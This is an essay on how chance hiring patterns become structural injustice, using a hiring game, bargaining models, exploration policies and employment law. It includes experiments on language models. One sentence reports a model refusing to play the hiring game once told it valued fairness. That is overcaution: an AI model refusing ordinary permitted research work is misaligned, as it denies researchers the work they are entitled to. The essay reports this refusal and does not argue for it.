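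Young's account of structural injustice explains how an injustice can exist without a wrongdoer. Her example in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She can't find anything affordable near her work, and when she does find a place, she can't pay the deposit. The people she deals with treat her decently and follow the rules, but she may still become homeless. For Young, a structural injustice exists when social processes put a large group of people at systematic risk of domination or deprivation while giving others wide opportunities, even if most of the people taking part are acting acceptably.

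Whether this applies to the stratified city depends on how badly off its cleaners are. If missing one pay packet could cost them their homes, and nearly all of them are Rekus because of how the city hires, they are in much the same position as Sandy. If they had secure homes and good public services, Rawls's objection would still apply but Young's would be weaker. The equal city isn't structurally unjust on Young's account. The hiring game is an imperfect illustration of her theory because a single adviser makes all the choices. The theory fits better where many employers each make a few hires and none controls the result.

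Friedrich Hayek argued that only conduct can be just or unjust, so an outcome that nobody planned is no more unjust than bad weather. But a city can change how it hires, and Young thinks everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, even if they aren't to blame for what has already happened. If she is right, we can accept that the sorting began innocently and still criticise people for doing nothing about it.

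### How an accidental pattern lasts

Samuel Bowles, Glenn Loury and Rajiv Sethi showed in *Group Inequality* (2014) that accidental inequalities can grow instead of soon disappearing, which gives more reason to act on them. In their model, two groups have the same range of abilities, and employers pay everyone with the same training equally. Training is easier for people who know others who have trained. Some of each person's contacts come from their own group, and the rest come at random from the whole population.

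We can see the mechanism in a simplified version with two villages. Let *g* be the gap between the percentages of people who have trained in each village, and let *h* be the share of contacts that people have only because of their village. Everyone's random contacts include the same mix of people, so the percentage of trained contacts differs between the villages by h × g. Suppose that each extra percentage point of trained contacts leads an extra 1.5% of young people to train. Then

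next generation's gap = 1.5 × h × g

An accidental gap grows whenever *h* is above two-thirds. If *h* is 0.9, a gap of 2 percentage points grows to 9 after five generations and 40 after ten. If *h* is 0.5, it shrinks to half a point after five. The total number of trained people doesn't grow in the same way, because training pays less as more people have it. The lower pay discourages people in both villages, but those who know fewer trained people have more trouble making up for it.

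Similarly, in the full model, equality is unstable if social segregation and the influence of contacts are strong enough, and even a tiny gap can then grow without any discrimination by employers. More mixing can make equality stable again. It can also make training easier for both groups if the disadvantaged group is small, but harder for both if it is large.

This supports part of Anderson's case against Shelby. Even if a city equalised its schools and incomes once, the next accidental gap could grow in the same way if people's contacts remained separate. The equal city also looks less secure. People who work only with others from their village will probably have few friends from elsewhere, so sorted workplaces may keep *h* high even where all the jobs are equally good.

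*Relations before Transactions* (Loury 2003) distinguishes "reward bias", unfair treatment of people who already have skills to offer, from "development bias", unequal access to the informal relationships that help people acquire skills. The problem in this model is development bias, since the employers show no reward bias. Loury considers development bias the larger obstacle for African Americans today, and expects it to be harder to remedy, because people who object to discrimination in hiring may not object when others choose their friends by race. In later work, Loury argues that separate social networks can preserve the effects of past discrimination indefinitely unless a society acts to reduce racial inequality. But Loury also values the freedom to choose one's associates, and doesn't think we should try to give everyone equal access to every network.

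An unfair arrangement can last even if the groups keep the same skills. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and the economist H. Peyton Young (2000) simulated people who meet in pairs to divide something worth 100. Each person asks for 30, 50 or 70. If their requests total 100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. People remember what their recent partners asked for and usually make the request that would do best against those partners, but occasionally they choose at random.

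When everyone looked alike, the population either settled on equal shares or kept having disputes, but no lasting upper and lower classes formed. The researchers then labelled 50 people "dark" and 50 "light" and let everyone remember their dealings with each group separately. The labels had no connection with ability. In some runs people still shared equally, but in others the labels began to matter. After 225 rounds of one run, people shared equally within each group, but when the groups met, dark people usually asked for 70 and light people for 30. In another run, dark people shared equally among themselves and took the larger share when they met light people, who couldn't agree with one another.

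A light person acting alone can't easily escape this. In these runs people remembered 20 partners. Suppose that *n* of the dark partners a light person remembers asked for 50 and the rest asked for 70. The light person can then expect 50 × n/20 from asking for 50, or a certain 30 from asking for 30, so asking for 50 is better only if *n* is at least 13. Dark people made a random choice one time in five, so they asked for 50 only about one time in fifteen. A light person would typically remember one or two such requests.

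Axtell and colleagues prove that equal sharing is the most stable outcome in the very long run, if people have long enough memories and rarely choose at random. But reaching it can take an enormous amount of time. Even with only ten people in each group, changes from the class system to equal sharing were too rare to study systematically. So eventual fairness may not help anyone living under the class system.

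These people's beliefs are better than the Toma City adviser's. Light people correctly expect dark people to ask for 70, dark people correctly expect light people to accept 30, and each makes the best available choice. The groups also share the full 100, so nothing goes to waste. True beliefs and optimal choices don't guarantee a fair result, even when the groups start out equal. Each light person is better off with 30 than with nothing, so they have a reason to accept 30 today. A defender of the harmlessness argument might cite this, but it doesn't show that the arrangement as a whole leaves light people no worse off than equal sharing would.

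*Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor 2022) explains why the labels make such a difference. People who all look alike can't follow a rule that gives one person 70 and the other 30, because nobody would know who should get which. Labels solve that problem, and they can also help people divide up work. Suppose two people have to do different jobs for a project to succeed. If each chooses a job at random, they succeed half the time, but if Tufas always do one job and Rekus the other, every mixed pair succeeds. Both villages gain from the rule, even if the Tufas have the better job and gain more.

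Such a rule can lead to greater inequality later. In an interview for *The Origins of Unfairness* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2021), O'Connor says that a division of labour usually benefits everyone, though not equally, and that the first inequality can lead to more serious ones. One reason is that people who have more to fall back on can hold out for a better deal. If a shortage of doctors made Tufas a little richer for a few years, they could use their savings to bargain for higher pay after the shortage ended. The equal city could become stratified this way without anyone's attitudes changing.

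Being in a minority can also be a disadvantage. According to a review of O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, members of a minority can learn to give way sooner because they deal with the majority more often than the majority deals with them. If one person in ten belongs to the minority and people meet at random, minority members have nine in ten of their meetings with the majority, while majority members have only one in ten with the minority. The minority therefore has more reason to adapt quickly and may settle for less before the majority has learned to compromise.

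These models show how inequality could arise but don't establish how it arose in any particular country. O'Connor acknowledges that the basic versions leave out coercion, which was central to the history of colonialism and slavery. The reviewer considers the objection that the explanation is too "bloodless" and seems to excuse oppressors, because if coordination alone can produce the pattern, it may be simply unequal and not unjust. The reviewer replies that members of privileged groups chose to take advantage of unfair conventions when things could have been otherwise.

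### When chance becomes injustice

According to the reviewer, the injustice lies in what people did after the convention arose. It is also implausible that the first skewed hire in Toma City was unjust. The adviser had no evidence and picked a Tufa, as a roll of a die might have done, so calling that hire unjust would imply that every fair lottery is unjust.

The injustice more plausibly begins when the pattern starts to limit later people's chances. There is no exact number of hires at which this happens, but thirty years of Tufa doctors still differs from one Tufa doctor. By then, Reku children in the stratified city have less money for training and know nobody who can tell them how to become a doctor. They are worse placed than equally able Tufa children because of things they had no part in.

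Whether the pattern is unjust does not seem to depend on whether people know about it and leave it in place. If it did, a city could avoid injustice by never recording which village its workers come from, even though Reku children would lose the same opportunities. Knowledge matters more to who is responsible. A mayor who had no way of noticing the pattern may be blameless, but one who does nothing after a statistician reports it has to justify that decision. A mayor who could easily have checked but preferred not to know is in a similar position.

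The duty Hellman proposes, not to compound an earlier injustice, applies to such later decisions. One of her examples is an insurer that charges a woman more for life insurance because her partner's violence makes her more likely to die early. The insurer didn't cause the violence, and its prediction may be right. Hellman thinks it still has a moral reason not to add to the victim's burden, though other considerations can outweigh that reason.

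Hellman's duty not to compound injustice presupposes an earlier injustice, and the hiring game doesn't begin with one. If the first Tufa hire wronged nobody, an adviser who relies on that Tufa's success isn't compounding an injustice. If the second hire is therefore innocent too, so is the third, and so on for all forty. Hellman's principle can't be used to identify the first injustice in such a series. That requires another principle, such as Rawls's principle about equal prospects or Mogensen's view that it is always slightly unfair to judge people's merits by a trait they didn't choose.

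Once the city has become unjust on one of these other grounds, Hellman's duty gives individual employers a reason to act differently. If a private clinic rejects a Reku because her school didn't teach chemistry, it uses the result of an unjust arrangement as its reason. This is true even though Rawls assigns the task of maintaining fair conditions mainly to institutions, so that the clinic might say the schools in the Reku district are the mayor's responsibility. The clinic may still be justified in rejecting her, since patients need competent doctors, but it has a reason to offer her training if it can.

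The case against the equal city is weaker. Its residents have less choice of work, and their prospects depend too heavily on how one occupation fares. A defender of the fourth premise can accept both complaints by counting them as harms or risks of harm, so the equal city doesn't clearly show that injustice can occur without harm. But even a weak complaint can be a good reason to change something if little would be lost by changing it. Opening every occupation to all four villages wouldn't lower the average quality of the work, but the adviser doesn't know this and still expects to lose something by trying a Reku.

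## Whether decision-makers owe exploration, and who pays for it

If the adviser could keep every occupation open to all four villages at no cost, it would be hard to excuse not doing so. This suggests an argument for a duty to explore:

1. The villages are identical, so hiring from a neglected village costs nothing in expectation.
2. Hiring from neglected villages prevents a pattern that would limit later applicants' chances.
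3. Anyone who can prevent such a pattern at no cost ought to do so.

The adviser therefore ought to try the other villages. The third premise requires very little. Peter Singer argued in 1972, writing about famine relief, that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, and here there is nothing to sacrifice. The main objection is to the first premise, because the adviser doesn't know that the villages are identical, and exploration would require a sacrifice if they weren't.

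### What a trial costs someone who doesn't know

Suppose a long record has convinced the adviser that Tufas succeed as doctors 90% of the time. Nobody has tried a Weki, and the adviser's belief about Wekis is flat, so hiring one carries an expected loss of 0.4 points. The adviser might hope to recover this by discovering that Wekis are better than Tufas. But a flat belief gives only a 1 in 10 chance that the Weki rate is above 0.9, and the average advantage if it is above 0.9 is 0.05. Knowing the exact Weki rate would therefore be worth

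0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 points for each later medical post

Even if a single trial revealed that rate exactly, the adviser would need 80 later jobs to make up for the loss, and the game has only forty. An adviser with these beliefs has no selfish reason to explore. A duty to explore would have to rest on the applicants' interests, and the adviser would have to accept what looks like a real loss to the mayor.

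However, most of that loss comes from the flat belief. An adviser who took the Tufas' record as evidence that nearly anyone can do the job would expect to lose almost nothing by hiring a Weki. So an adviser who says that exploration loses too much needs a reason to expect so little of people they have never tried.

The loss is also limited if this more generous expectation is wrong. If Wekis succeed only 60% of the time, five trial hires lower the expected score by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points, or about 4%.

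How much an employer should risk depends on the job, because an incompetent surgeon does more damage than an incompetent waiter. But trying unfamiliar groups first in jobs where failure does little harm can create the pattern the trials were supposed to prevent, since people tend to reward Wekis who wait tables well with more work as waiters. To find out whether Wekis make good doctors, the adviser has to hire some as doctors, perhaps under supervision.

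Not knowing which option is better can also be a reason to explore, because the chooser's favourite may be the worse one. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two peers, one better than the other. The agents typically settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard exploration algorithm mostly chose the better peer and occasionally checked the other. Exploration can therefore serve the chooser's own goal when groups differ, but when they are identical the benefit goes to the applicants.

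A short trial period wouldn't be enough to protect them. Suppose the adviser hires ten people from each village and then always hires from the village with the best average. A village whose workers succeed 90% of the time still has a 26% chance of eight or fewer successes in its ten trials, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the four villages is 71%. The adviser would probably never hire from that village again, because the leading village's average would stay close to 90%. The second premise therefore holds only if the adviser keeps trying villages with poor records.

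An adviser who kept exploring would eventually become fairly sure that the villages were identical. They would then have nothing left to learn from spreading the jobs, but they could no longer say that doing so led to much worse results. The reason to spread the jobs would then be the applicants' equal claims.

### Three changes that affected human choosers

If the expected cost of exploration causes the sorting, lowering that cost should reduce it. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes with Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* tested this prediction in simulations and then with 807 people, who played either the original hiring game or one of three altered versions. One version paid a bonus for diverse hiring. Another lowered the success rates without the players' knowledge. In the third, random travel restrictions usually prevented players from choosing two of the four villages.

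The table gives the effect of each change compared with the original game. In the earlier experiment, the gap in evenness between players who chose freely and players who watched random hiring was 0.476, and the third column compares each effect with that gap.

| Change to the game | Increase in evenness of choices | As a share of the earlier gap | Reduction in distance between impressions of the villages |
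|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for diverse hiring | 0.390 | 82% | 0.339 |
| Lower success rates | 0.402 | 84% | 0.693 |
| Villages unavailable at random | 0.319 | 67% | 0.294 |

All three changes made people spread their hires much more evenly, but their effects on beliefs were less certain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the bonus runs from a reduction of 0.07 to one of 0.60. So it seems easier to change whom people hire than what they think of the groups. Lower success rates had the largest effect on beliefs, but this may be partly because players saw people from every village fail and thought poorly of them all.

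None of these changes transfers easily to real hiring. No employer would make its workers fail more often to encourage variety, although the psychologists suggest that harder assessments could have a similar effect. They also expect some institutions to resist paying for demographic diversity, and recognise that making groups unavailable raises ethical concerns. A Tufa who applied on the wrong day would lose her chance for a reason unconnected with her. But everyone else would face the same risk in turn, and she would still have better prospects than a Weki in a sorted city.

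### What changed the language models' choices

Wu and colleagues tried a wider range of changes on language models. The simplest ones, asking a model to reason first and raising the temperature (a setting that makes its choice of words more random), had little effect. At a temperature of 1.5, three of the four models tested showed no statistically significant change. The fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, sorted less, but its stratification index of 0.91 was still above the human score of 0.84. Raising the temperature has little effect when a model is already almost certain. A model that gives one of two villages a 99% chance at a temperature of 1 will still choose it about 96% of the time at 1.5.

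Lowering every success rate from 90% to 10% worked better, because the models stop favouring a group that usually fails. Even so, only GPT-4o with direct answers and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored below 0.25, the score for random hiring. Llama 4 Maverick fell to 0.31 when it reasoned first but stayed at 1.23 when it answered directly. Wu and colleagues then gave GPT-4o more realistic rates, based on its own estimates of the share of the population that could succeed at each job (6% to 87%). Its index rose again, to 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with reasoning.

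More information about the applicants also helped in part. In the refugee version of the game, Wu and colleagues told the models each person's age, education or both. In another test, they instead gave hair colour and tattoo shape, which should matter much less.

| Information added | Average fall in the index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
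| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Relevant details reduced the sorting more, though Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 still scored around 0.6. These scores may understate how much the models sorted people, because the index measured only sorting by ethnic group. It would also have fallen if the models had started sending older people to one region and graduates to another.

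Wu and colleagues asked the models to try to be fair, told them that they valued equality and fairness, or described Toma City as a place that valued diversity. Each of these appeals to values sometimes reduced sorting, but none did so reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play after being told that it valued equality and fairness.

By far the most effective change was a bonus in the instructions. For each hire, the adviser earned an extra

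1/(1 + n)

points, where n is the number of people from the same village already hired for that kind of job. The first Weki in medicine therefore brings a bonus of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. After ten Tufa successes in medicine, an adviser with flat beliefs values another Tufa at 0.92 + 1/11 = 1.01 and the first Weki at 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the Weki gets the job. Nearly all the models ended up below both the random score and the score of people who had played for a similar bonus. Gemini was the exception.

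The bonus was large enough to discourage sorting. With ten jobs of each kind, a fully sorted city earns about 11.7 bonus points and an evenly mixed one about 26.7. An adviser who sorted would therefore give up 15 points, compared with the 36 they can expect from successful hires. The models were evidently able to spread the jobs, since they did so when the bonus rewarded it. That makes it harder to defend the original sorting as something the choosers couldn't help, but somebody still has to decide to offer the bonus.

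If the villages really differ, the bonus can lead to worse hiring. Wu and colleagues tested it in a game where each village was suited to a different kind of work, and the models made fewer successful hires with the bonus than without it. Suppose each village succeeds 90% of the time in its own kind of work and 10% of the time elsewhere. An adviser who knew this could expect 36 successes without the bonus. With the bonus, the adviser would earn most by giving three of every ten jobs to unsuited villages, one job to each, and could expect only about 26 successes.

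The loss would be proportionally smaller over a longer series of jobs because the bonus shrinks. If Wekis were 30 percentage points less likely than Tufas to succeed as doctors, the bonus would outweigh that difference for only three Weki hires, since 1, 1/2 and 1/3 are above 0.3 but 1/4 is not. The total loss would be 0.9 points. A bonus that encourages a few trials and then fades therefore meets much of the objection about losses, but a bonus that rewarded equal numbers indefinitely would not.

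### A subsidy that ends

Komiyama and Noda propose a similar policy for their model, in which a series of firms can go on underestimating a minority because they have hired too few of its members. For each candidate, the government calculates the highest skill that is reasonably plausible given the evidence. If a firm hires the candidate, the government pays it the difference between that figure and the best estimate of the candidate's skill. The payment is large when firms know little about a group and shrinks as they learn more.

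In the earlier example, a minority candidate has a score of 6, but firms predict her skill to be only 1.8, or 0.3 per point. If firms have hired so few minority workers that up to 1.1 per point is still plausible, her skill could be as high as 6.6, and the subsidy for hiring her is 4.8. A majority candidate with a score of 2 has a predicted skill of 2, and firms know enough about his group to rule out anything above, say, 2.1, so the subsidy for hiring him is only 0.1. With the subsidies, the firm compares 6.6 with 2.1 and hires the minority candidate, who is in fact more skilled.

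If the government never stops paying the subsidy, the total cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires. Komiyama and Noda therefore prefer a subsidy that ends once the gap between the best guess and the optimistic figure is small enough. Firms' losses from bad hiring stay about as low, but the total subsidy hardly grows with the number of hires. A temporary policy should also be easier to introduce and cheaper to administer than a permanent one.

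The government can stop paying because candidates differ. Once firms have a roughly correct view of the minority, its strongest candidates win jobs without help, and each hire improves the firms' estimate. In the pure version of Toma City, however, nobody's exam results stand out, so nothing would correct an adviser who began to neglect a village again, and the sorting could return. On when to stop paying, Komiyama and Noda cite a laboratory experiment by Dianat, Echenique and Yariv in which the benefits of affirmative action were short-lived if it ended before people had changed their beliefs.

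### A place at the interview

Komiyama and Noda also study the Rooney Rule, which requires no subsidy or hiring quota. The US National Football League's original version required teams to interview ethnic-minority candidates for head coaching and other senior jobs. The league named the rule after Dan Rooney, who had chaired its diversity committee. Companies including Amazon and Facebook later adopted versions of it.

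In the model, each firm picks two finalists, interviews them, and learns something that their applications didn't show. The rule requires one finalist from each group. Without it, a firm with many majority candidates usually picks two of them, and so learns nothing more about its minority candidates.

This works only if interviews are informative. Suppose the majority finalist has a predicted skill of 6 and the minority finalist 1. The minority finalist gets the job only if the interviews raise her predicted skill by at least 5 relative to her rival's. If the change in a finalist's prediction after an interview has a standard deviation of about 2, this happens about 4% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1, it happens about once in 5,000 interviews, so the firms learn almost nothing.

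The rule also disadvantages some majority candidates. If ten majority candidates and one minority candidate apply, and the groups are equally skilled, the two best applicants both come from the majority 82% of the time (10/11 × 9/10). In those cases the second-best applicant loses an interview to someone who is probably weaker, and this continues even after firms have learned to judge both groups correctly. Komiyama and Noda worry that the rule may unfairly deprive skilled majority workers of opportunities. In their simulations, firms did best when the rule applied to the first 100 of 1,000 hires and then ended.

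The second-best applicant has a reasonable complaint. Other majority candidates benefited when firms underestimated the minority earlier, but that doesn't answer her, because she may not have benefited herself. Until the firms learn to judge the minority, though, her place among the finalists depends partly on their mistake. Her complaint is stronger once they have corrected it, which is another reason to end the rule then. In Toma City, where no applicant is better than another, a Tufa who loses a post to a Weki can't complain of losing it to someone weaker.

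### Who should bear the cost

These policies place the burden of exploration on different people. The public pays for a subsidy, some majority candidates bear the burden under the Rooney Rule, and each employer pays for its own trials under a bare duty to explore.

A duty to explore, on its own, would be hard on conscientious employers because others could copy what they learn. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018) show that a decision-maker who learns alone has to keep sampling every option, and even with the best methods their regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Someone who watches an effective learner can keep their own regret below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. In some cases they need to see only the learner's choices, not the results. So a hospital could let a rival try doctors from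 every village and then copy its hiring. The proofs assume that one option really is the best, so they apply to employers who are looking for real differences.

This is a good argument for sharing the cost. If all employers gain from evidence about a neglected group, it is fairer to fund the trials from taxes, or to require every employer to run them, than to rely on the most conscientious employers. The argument is weaker for an employer with thousands of vacancies, which would itself use most of what it learned.

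The people an employer tries out may also bear some of the burden of exploration. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) raised this concern about automated systems that experiment on their users, including in transport and healthcare. It applied three principles from research on human subjects: protect people's autonomy, minimise the risks to them, and distribute those risks fairly. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one. For instance, a navigation app that sends a driver down an untested road may make her late so that other drivers get better directions.

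Raghavan and colleagues also show that one group's presence can make another group worse off. In an example based on driving directions, a standard exploring algorithm serves a minority of users well when it serves only them, but if it also serves the majority, the minority's total loss grows with the square root of the number of users. In a slightly different version of the example, the minority gains from the majority's presence. No algorithm can come close to the better outcome in every such case. But if users differ enough from one another, an algorithm that never deliberately explores can learn almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority nearly disappears.

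Hiring differs from these cases because the person an employer tries out gets a job. The first Weki doctor is probably glad to be hired, and if she has a 90% chance of success, her patients run no more risk than they would with a Tufa. The immediate loser is the Tufa who would otherwise have got the job. He loses an advantage that came from other people's early luck, and if the adviser spreads the jobs evenly, he still has as good a chance as anyone else.

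The first Weki doctor does carry one burden that a Tufa doesn't. If she fails, people may take it as evidence about every Weki, whereas one more result barely changes the Tufas' reputation. An employer can reduce this burden by hiring several people from the neglected group. The chance that a single Weki hire fails is 10%, but the chance that most of three fail is below 3%.

Placing refugees is more like the navigation app case. The psychologists discuss a proposal to send refugees to places where people like them have done well before. They accept that this may suit refugees in the short term, but predict that it will lead to stereotypes and discrimination later. To avoid this, an official would have to send some people to places that looked less promising for them. Those people, who may have few other options, would bear the whole risk for the sake of later arrivals. An employer's duty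 to try someone new doesn't imply that officials may do this without the refugees' consent.

### Whether it is wrong to count groups

A diversity bonus requires the adviser to record everyone's village and use it to decide who gets the next job. Someone who objects to sorting people by village might object to this too.

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen defines a system as directly treating groups differently if its predictions depend on group membership. This is direct discrimination only if it also disadvantages people and is in some respect morally bad. A Tufa who loses a post because ten Tufas already have one is disadvantaged because of his village, so whether this is direct discrimination depends on whether it is in some respect morally bad.

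Mogensen's principle is that judging people's merits by a trait they didn't choose is objectionable. By that principle, passing over a Tufa to learn about Wekis seems less bad than the sorting. An adviser who passes over a Weki as a poor prospect makes such a judgement, but one who passes over a Tufa because they already know enough about Tufas implies nothing about how good he is. The Weki who gets the post might object to serving as a source of information about her village, but she wants the job for her own reasons, and the adviser would learn something from whomever they hired.

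A more practical objection is that if the mayor pays a bonus for each village, everyone has to know which village they belong to, and a trait that meant little before could begin to shape how people see one another. A lottery would avoid this, because the adviser could draw a name without knowing anyone's village. It would also be fairer to each applicant, so it seems better than a bonus in the pure game. The case for a bonus is stronger where employers have other relevant information about candidates, which a lottery would ignore.

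Even an employer who ignores group membership when hiring has a reason to count how many people it hired from each group, because a mayor without such records couldn't tell whether the city was sorted or which employers were responsible. The European Union recently made this counting easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases.

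### Responsibility without blame

Suppose the mayor's statisticians discover after thirty years that the city is sorted. The adviser followed the evidence and meant no harm. But people can be responsible for repairing something without being to blame for it, so it is not necessarily unfair to ask the adviser to put things right. Bernard Williams gives the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels, and he may reasonably want to do something for the family.

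The philosopher David Miller distinguishes several grounds for holding someone responsible for remedying a problem: they caused it, they are morally to blame for it, they are best placed to solve it, or they share a community with the people it affects. The adviser isn't to blame but meets the other conditions, and if the villages are identical, the adviser loses nothing in expectation by changing course. So it would be odd to excuse the adviser just because they began in good faith.

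An employer with one post to fill contributed little to the pattern and can do little about it, but the mayor can require open competition for posts, pay for training and collect the figures. If the mayor does these things, an individual employer may only need to follow the rules. If the mayor does nothing, employers still have a reason to act, but each can fairly say that it shouldn't have to bear the cost alone.

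Repair may also require more than ending the favouritism. Suppose all current doctors are Tufas, doctors work for thirty years, and one in thirty retires each year. If every village gets a quarter of the new posts from now on, Wekis will make up about 8% of doctors after ten years and 25% after thirty. Excluding Tufas from new posts altogether would bring the Wekis to 25% in 22.5 years, seven and a half years sooner, but a generation of young Tufas would lose any chance of a medical career. Money for training and information about medical careers would help young Wekis sooner, and no one person would lose as much.

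### What the law requires

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 goes further than most of the philosophical accounts. It forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers or applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Ancestral village isn't on the list, though a court might count it as national origin if the villagers belonged to distinct peoples.

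If the law did protect villages, the adviser couldn't defend their choices by showing that their beliefs were accurate. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay almost 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistic was correct, but the Supreme Court held that the policy violated Title VII, because the law protects individuals and many women don't live as long as the average man. The adviser's position is weaker than the employer's, because the adviser's belief about Wekis is false.

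Showing that the jobs were equally good wouldn't be much of a defence either. *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) concerned a police sergeant who said that her department had transferred her out of a specialist unit because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost a regular schedule and other advantages. The Supreme Court held that she had to show some harm to the terms or conditions of her employment, but that it didn't have to be significant. A Reku in the equal city could probably meet this standard if her employer moved her from medicine to equally well-paid cleaning because of her village.

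Title VII protects Tufas too, which limits how employers may explore. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court let an employer consider sex under a moderate, temporary plan to correct a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. But in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that majority-group members who claim discrimination don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. In March 2025, the federal agency that enforces Title VII warned employers that choosing people for interviews by race or sex could be unlawful. An employer that adopted a diversity bonus or a strict version of the Rooney Rule would therefore take a legal risk.

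The safest course under Title VII is to leave group membership out of the decision. In Toma City, the adviser then couldn't tell the four applicants apart and might as well draw lots. The statute imposes no general duty to explore groups, but an employer who ignores group membership has much less need to explore.

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses the feedback loop, but only in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Systems that screen job applicants count as high-risk.

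This rule doesn't apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 amendments set 2 December 2027 as the start date for the main requirements on high-risk systems of this kind. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists employment screening among the affected systems and gives the original date as 2 August 2026.

The rule is also unclear about a language model in the adviser's role. The developer may have finished training the model before selling it, so in one sense it no longer learns. But each recommendation and its result are added to the text the model uses to make the next recommendation, and this was enough to produce sorting in the hiring game. If courts count only changes to the model itself as learning, Article 15(4) will not cover such a system. The article does not apply to human managers who sort people in the same way.
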